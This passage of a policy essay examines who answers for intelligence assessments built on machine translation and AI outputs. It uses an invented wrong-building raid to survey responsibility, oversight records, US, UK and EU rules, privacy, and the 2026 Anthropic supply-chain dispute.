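The new sentence mentions the software that chose the clips but not the software that translated the call. Once two language analysts had checked the translation against the recording, the model's error rate no longer mattered much to the reader. But nobody had watched the rest of the footage, so the reader still needed to know how the clips were chosen.

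In the next sentence, the analyst would use a likelihood term to say how likely it is that this building is the workshop. She would give her confidence and the reasons for it in a third sentence, because ODNI does not allow a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An annex could give the software versions, the family name that the language analyst rejected and the specialist's voice comparison. A scientific adviser could consult the annex, while a police commander could see from the main text that he should ask about the other four buildings before searching this one.

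If the police had to act before a language analyst was free, the clause about the call would need to change, perhaps to "according to a machine translation that nobody has checked against the recording". The commander would then know that the translation might mean the opposite of what the caller said, and that someone who knows the dialect could check by listening to the four-minute call.

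## Who answers for an assessment built on machine outputs

Suppose that in the invented case the police could not wait, and the agency sent its assessment before anyone had checked the call. Officers broke into the building on Thursday night and injured a man who was unpacking furniture. A dialect speaker who played the recording the next day heard the caller say "orchard", where the speech recogniser had transcribed "workshop". The only name on the assessment is that of the all-source analyst, who does not know the dialect.

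Many other people could have prevented the mistake, and some of them never saw the assessment.

| Who | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the recogniser | It had little training data in the dialect and prints a likely word when the sound is unclear | Made it mark gaps, stored alternatives such as "orchard" and reported error rates by dialect |
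| Official who bought it | The supplier had tested it on other kinds of recording | Made testing, version control and record-keeping conditions of the contract |
| Tester | How often it made serious errors on the agency's own calls in this dialect | Refused to approve it for use in assessments, or sent analysts the figure |
| Language analyst | What the caller said, if someone had sent her the call | Corrected the transcript |
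| All-source analyst | Nobody had checked the translation | Asked for a source check, or stated in the assessment that there had been none |
| Reviewing manager | How many calls needed checking and how many hours the language analysts had | Reduced the workload or held back the assessment |
| Police commander | One unchecked line pointed to this building, if the assessment told him so | Watched the building first, or knocked |

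In this chain, the people who knew most about the software had little influence over the assessment. The tester may have found serious errors in 30 per cent of translations from this dialect, but he did not know that anyone was writing about a workshop, and the analyst who wrote the assessment had never seen his figure.

The buyer has more influence over the developer than anyone later in the chain, because the developer has most reason to accept conditions before it is paid. A commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations argues that what governments require and buy over the next three years will determine for a generation which AI companies operate at scale, and on whose terms. If the agency's contract doesn't give it access to test results or version histories, its analysts will have trouble getting them later.

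### When it is fair to blame the signing analyst

It is fair to blame an analyst for a machine's error only if she could reasonably have caught it or kept it out of the assessment. To do that, she needs to know the software's limits and have access to the original material, enough time and the authority to refuse.

Knowing the software's limits means knowing how well it performs on this dialect and whether the agency has approved it for use in assessments. Babuta and colleagues argue that operators can keep ultimate accountability only if people without technical skills can interpret and criticise a system's margins of error. This makes designers partly responsible for whether an analyst can answer for her work. But she cannot plead ignorance if she had the test results and did not read them.

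Access to the original has to include access to someone who understands it. Replaying the call would not have helped the all-source analyst learn that the caller said "orchard". A manager who assigns a language analyst 40 calls when the analyst has time to check only 16 bears much of the responsibility for what she misses. Authority means that she can keep a doubtful sentence out of the assessment without damaging her career. If a senior officer puts the sentence back, he should answer for it.

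An analyst may meet these conditions for one decision and not for another. In the invented case, she could not have detected the misheard word, so it would be unfair to blame her for it. But she knew nobody had checked the translation and could have added a clause saying so, so she is responsible for leaving it out. If she had included it, more of the responsibility for the search would have passed to the commander.

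People can still make mistakes when all four conditions are met. A competent language analyst might play a bad recording five times and still hear "workshop". She would have done nothing wrong, but the injured man would still deserve an explanation and compensation from the state. An agency that pays only after it has found someone to blame gives its staff a reason to hide mistakes and leaves some victims with nothing.

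### Moral crumple zones and meaningful human control

Organisations sometimes blame the person nearest to an accident, even when that person had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a moral crumple zone in a 2019 article of that name. She compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

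One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A control panel light showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude had to take over. In both cases, much of the blame fell on the operators.

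Two famous accidents cannot show how often this happens. The Air France pilots also made serious mistakes, so a person in a crumple zone may still be partly at fault. But Elish's argument applies strongly to the all-source analyst, who had only an English sentence and could not compare it with the call, whereas the pilots had controls that could have saved the aircraft.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more demanding test than whether a person approved the result. The test has two conditions, tracking and tracing. They were writing about systems such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, but the conditions also suit a chain of people and software.

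The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, uncertainty about a word in a recording is a good reason not to break down a door. An agency could test whether its process responds to that reason by replacing a clear "workshop" in a recording with an unclear one. If the recogniser prints "workshop" both times and the assessment does not change, the process fails the tracking condition, however many people approved the assessment.

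Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who is in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold him or her responsible for those effects. The process fails this condition if the developer understands the recogniser but has no idea that police act on its output, while the analyst accepts responsibility but knows nothing about the recogniser.

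Under this account, the person with meaningful control could be the official who decided which dialects the software was fit for, rather than the person who signs the assessment, provided that the official understood how analysts would use the software. The account leaves open how well someone must understand a neural network before an outcome can be traced to them.

An agency has good reasons to keep putting a single name on an assessment, even though someone might conclude from Elish that it should stop. When seven people share responsibility, each can assume that another has done the check. An analyst who knows that her name will be on the assessment has a reason to ask who listened to the call. An injured man, or an inspector acting for him, also needs someone to question first. If nobody signs, the agency can tell him that the system produced the error.

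This reply justifies requiring a signature as a way to make the signatory careful and to start an inquiry, but it does not show that she deserves the blame for whatever the inquiry finds. Signing also makes her careful only if she can act on her doubts. An agency could keep the benefits by having people sign for what they control. The language analyst would sign for the words, the speech specialist for the voice comparison and the manager for the time allowed. The all-source analyst would sign for the reasoning and for accurately describing which outputs nobody had checked.

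### American rules after June 2026

American intelligence agencies have had six principles of AI ethics since 2020. According to MeriTalk, they cover respect for the law, transparency and accountability, objectivity, human-centred use, security, and reliance on science. They do not change any existing law or policy. ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* describes the principles and the accompanying framework as guidance for personnel, so they are not binding on their own.

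Two later rules gave them more force. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards* summarises a statute that requires the Director to maintain AI policies that follow the ethics guidance. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the community-wide directive that contains the marking rule, then made adherence to the guidance a minimum safeguard for every intelligence agency.

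The directive gives staff the authority to challenge and reject AI findings. This provision does not require anyone to check a translation, or give an analyst the time or language skills to do so. In the invented case, the agency could have complied with it and still sent the police to the wrong building.

The directive also relies on a framework that the White House has since withdrawn. The Biden administration issued the framework in October 2024 with its national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. The framework's text, in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, barred agencies from disseminating analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they gave readers sufficient warning. It also barred them from removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the warning rule applied only to analysis based "solely" on AI outputs, an assessment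 that combined an unchecked translation with one paragraph of an analyst's reasoning could have gone out without a warning.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agency heads must follow the new memorandum, which makes them and military commanders accountable for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties. The published text does not require a person to check an assessment, though the memorandum also has a classified annex. The memorandum creates no right that a court can enforce, so the injured man could not sue under it.

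The memorandum gave officials until early September to issue a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems, and until early October to submit standard methods for testing that AI. The policy and testing methods could help analysts more than the memorandum itself if they require tests on an agency's own languages and recordings.

It is unclear how much of ICD 505 is still in force. The directive told agencies to base their risk management on the 2024 framework, which no longer has authority. The words "associated guidance" might also include the directive itself. In July 2026 ODNI still listed the directive, but on an archive site, which is weak evidence that it remains in force. The intelligence community's own website lists a framework with almost the same name as the rescinded one under *SI Ethics* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). President Trump has ordered officials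 to use that term for AI in official documents, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*, so someone may simply have replaced the old term throughout the site.

The administration argues that the earlier rules slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy and made agencies dependent on single suppliers. The privacy group EPIC disagrees, and in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. How much readers of assessments lose in practice depends mostly on whether ICD 505 remains in force. Its marking rule covers any intelligence data that AI has substantially influenced, so it would do more than the narrow warning rule that has gone.

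Congress has also added some duties. A December 2025 law provides for chief AI officers in the intelligence agencies and requires them to track how their AI systems perform, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community and would give the community's inspector general new powers. ICD 505 already calls for such an officer, but a director could not abolish a post created by statute.

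### British and European law

In Britain the main binding law is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs how the agencies intercept and use communications. A minister and a senior judge must both approve most interception warrants. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects the agencies, which must report their errors to it. A panel of technical experts advises the commissioner. People who believe an agency has acted unlawfully towards them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can order compensation.

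These safeguards mostly concern whether an agency may collect and examine a call, and much less whether it understood the call correctly. In the Act, "examination" means that people read, look at or listen to the material. An agency must have a necessary and proportionate reason before its staff examine material collected in bulk, but the Act does not require the person examining a translated call to know the original language.

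British data protection law bars the intelligence agencies from relying solely on automated processing to make decisions that significantly affect someone, with some exceptions, including one for national security. An analyst's approval might be enough to put a decision outside this rule, even if she had no way to find an error in the machine's output.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private company. An intelligence service therefore need not meet the Act's requirements for such systems. But if the service lends its speaker identification system to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to that use.

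Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers will have to design the systems so that those people can understand the systems' limits and stay alert to automation bias. Two qualified people will have to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions, including for police. These requirements come closer to the conditions for fair responsibility than anything in the public American rules. But the Act excludes national security uses, where errors may be hardest for outsiders to discover.

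### What an overseer needs to see

An inspector investigating the search will want to know why the assessment said "workshop" and whether anyone could have known better. The agency can answer only if it kept the right records while producing the assessment.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Whether the agency had approved this version for the dialect, and which other assessments may contain the same error |
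| Input, including background information | Whether the recogniser had received a name or place before it wrote the transcript |
| Output, with alternatives and scores | What the analyst saw, and whether "orchard" had been a close second |
| Edits, with the editor's name | Whether software or a person first wrote "workshop" |
| Reviewer and language skills | Whether the reviewer could have heard the mistake |
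| Time spent and audio played | Whether the reviewer could have listened to the whole call |

The agency must save the output itself, because the same model may produce something different next time and the supplier may have withdrawn that version. Records of how long a reviewer had a recording open are useful mainly for showing that a check did not happen. A reviewer who had a four-minute call open for 40 seconds cannot have heard it all at normal speed, but one who had it open for half an hour may not have been listening. If managers turn these times into targets, reviewers will simply learn to leave recordings playing.

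Inspectors can find common failures by reconstructing a random sample of assessments rather than all of them. If one assessment in ten relies on a translation that nobody checked, an inspector who draws 30 at random has about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one such assessment. A sample of that size would probably miss a failure that affects only a rare dialect.

ICD 505 requires much of this record-keeping. Agencies must list their models in a central registry, audit their AI systems periodically and set up ways for staff to report misuse. An agency must also give at least 30 days' notice before changing its AI in a way that could seriously disrupt another's work, which would help an analyst who relies on a recogniser that another agency runs. But each agency audits its own systems, and the directive requires only that the agency's own personnel be able to verify the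 results, so an outside inspector would have to rely on other powers to verify them.

Outside bodies have published very little about whether AI has led analysts to wrong conclusions. The American inspectors general kept their evaluation of the NGA's use of Maven secret. In 2022 the Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, examined tools that the country's intelligence services use to search open and commercial data automatically, and found that the law provided too few safeguards for them. That finding concerns the legal basis for using the tools and does not show how accurate they were.

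A British case about ordinary data storage suggests why records matter to overseers. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had for years held data unlawfully because it had not applied the required rules on keeping and deleting it. The judges who approve warrants depend on what an agency tells them about its systems. An agency that does not know where its copies of a call have gone cannot tell the judges, and it cannot trace a mistaken transcript.

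Keeping everything for an inspector would conflict with the law, which also requires agencies to delete private material they no longer need. An agency could keep the recordings behind its published assessments, because someone may later need redress, and keep only technical records for calls it discarded.

### Does machine processing lessen intrusion?

Babuta and colleagues describe two views on privacy. One is that AI can reduce intrusion because fewer people read or listen to private material. The other is that an algorithm that processes a call intrudes on the speakers as much as a person would. Babuta and colleagues add that AI may let agencies process material they previously lacked the staff or technology to examine, and that agencies must consider this when judging whether an intrusion is proportionate.

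The earlier triage example shows how the same software can have both effects. The software flagged 500 of 10,000 calls, including 90 of the 100 that mattered. Language analysts who listened to 500 calls at random would find about five that mattered. They could find five by listening to about 28 flagged calls instead, leaving several hundred private conversations unheard. But an agency is more likely to have them listen to all 500 flagged calls and find the 90. People would then hear as many calls as they would without the software, and the software would also have transcribed the other 9,500.

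In its 2021 judgment on British bulk interception, *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights treated interception as a process that interferes more with privacy as it moves from initial collection, through automatic selection, to examination by an analyst and use of the result. On this view, machine processing intrudes on privacy, but usually less than examination by an analyst.

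This view is more convincing than either extreme, provided that what a machine produces counts as well as what it accesses. A program that processes a call and deletes everything has done the speakers little harm. If it stores a searchable transcript under a person's name, officials can find and use that person's words years later. Mistakes extend the intrusion to more people. In the illustrative voice search, the threshold system wrongly flagged about 1,000 recordings of other people, any of whom might then be put under further surveillance. Babuta and colleagues warn that algorithmic profiling of individuals could be more intrusive than manual analysis, and would raise further human rights concerns if people thought it biased.

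### Limits set by suppliers

Suppliers can restrict what an agency does with their models, through contract terms or by training a model to refuse certain requests. In 2026 such restrictions led to a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

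The government argues that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during a military operation and lead to deaths. The news site Defense One reported that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April, without naming Anthropic, that the agency could not let "the whims of a single company" constrain its use of AI. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argues that the government punished it for its views, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

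Courts have reached different results under the two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude the company's products from its own work but does not bar them from the rest of the government.

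The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law, like the other, required malicious intent.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full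 court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

An open refusal to translate a call is inconvenient for an analyst but easy to notice, whereas a silent change to the model could introduce errors that nobody expects. The June memorandum addresses this risk by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Replacing a supplier also changes the errors, so an agency has to test the new translation model on the dialects it works with before it can fairly ask anyone to sign for the results.
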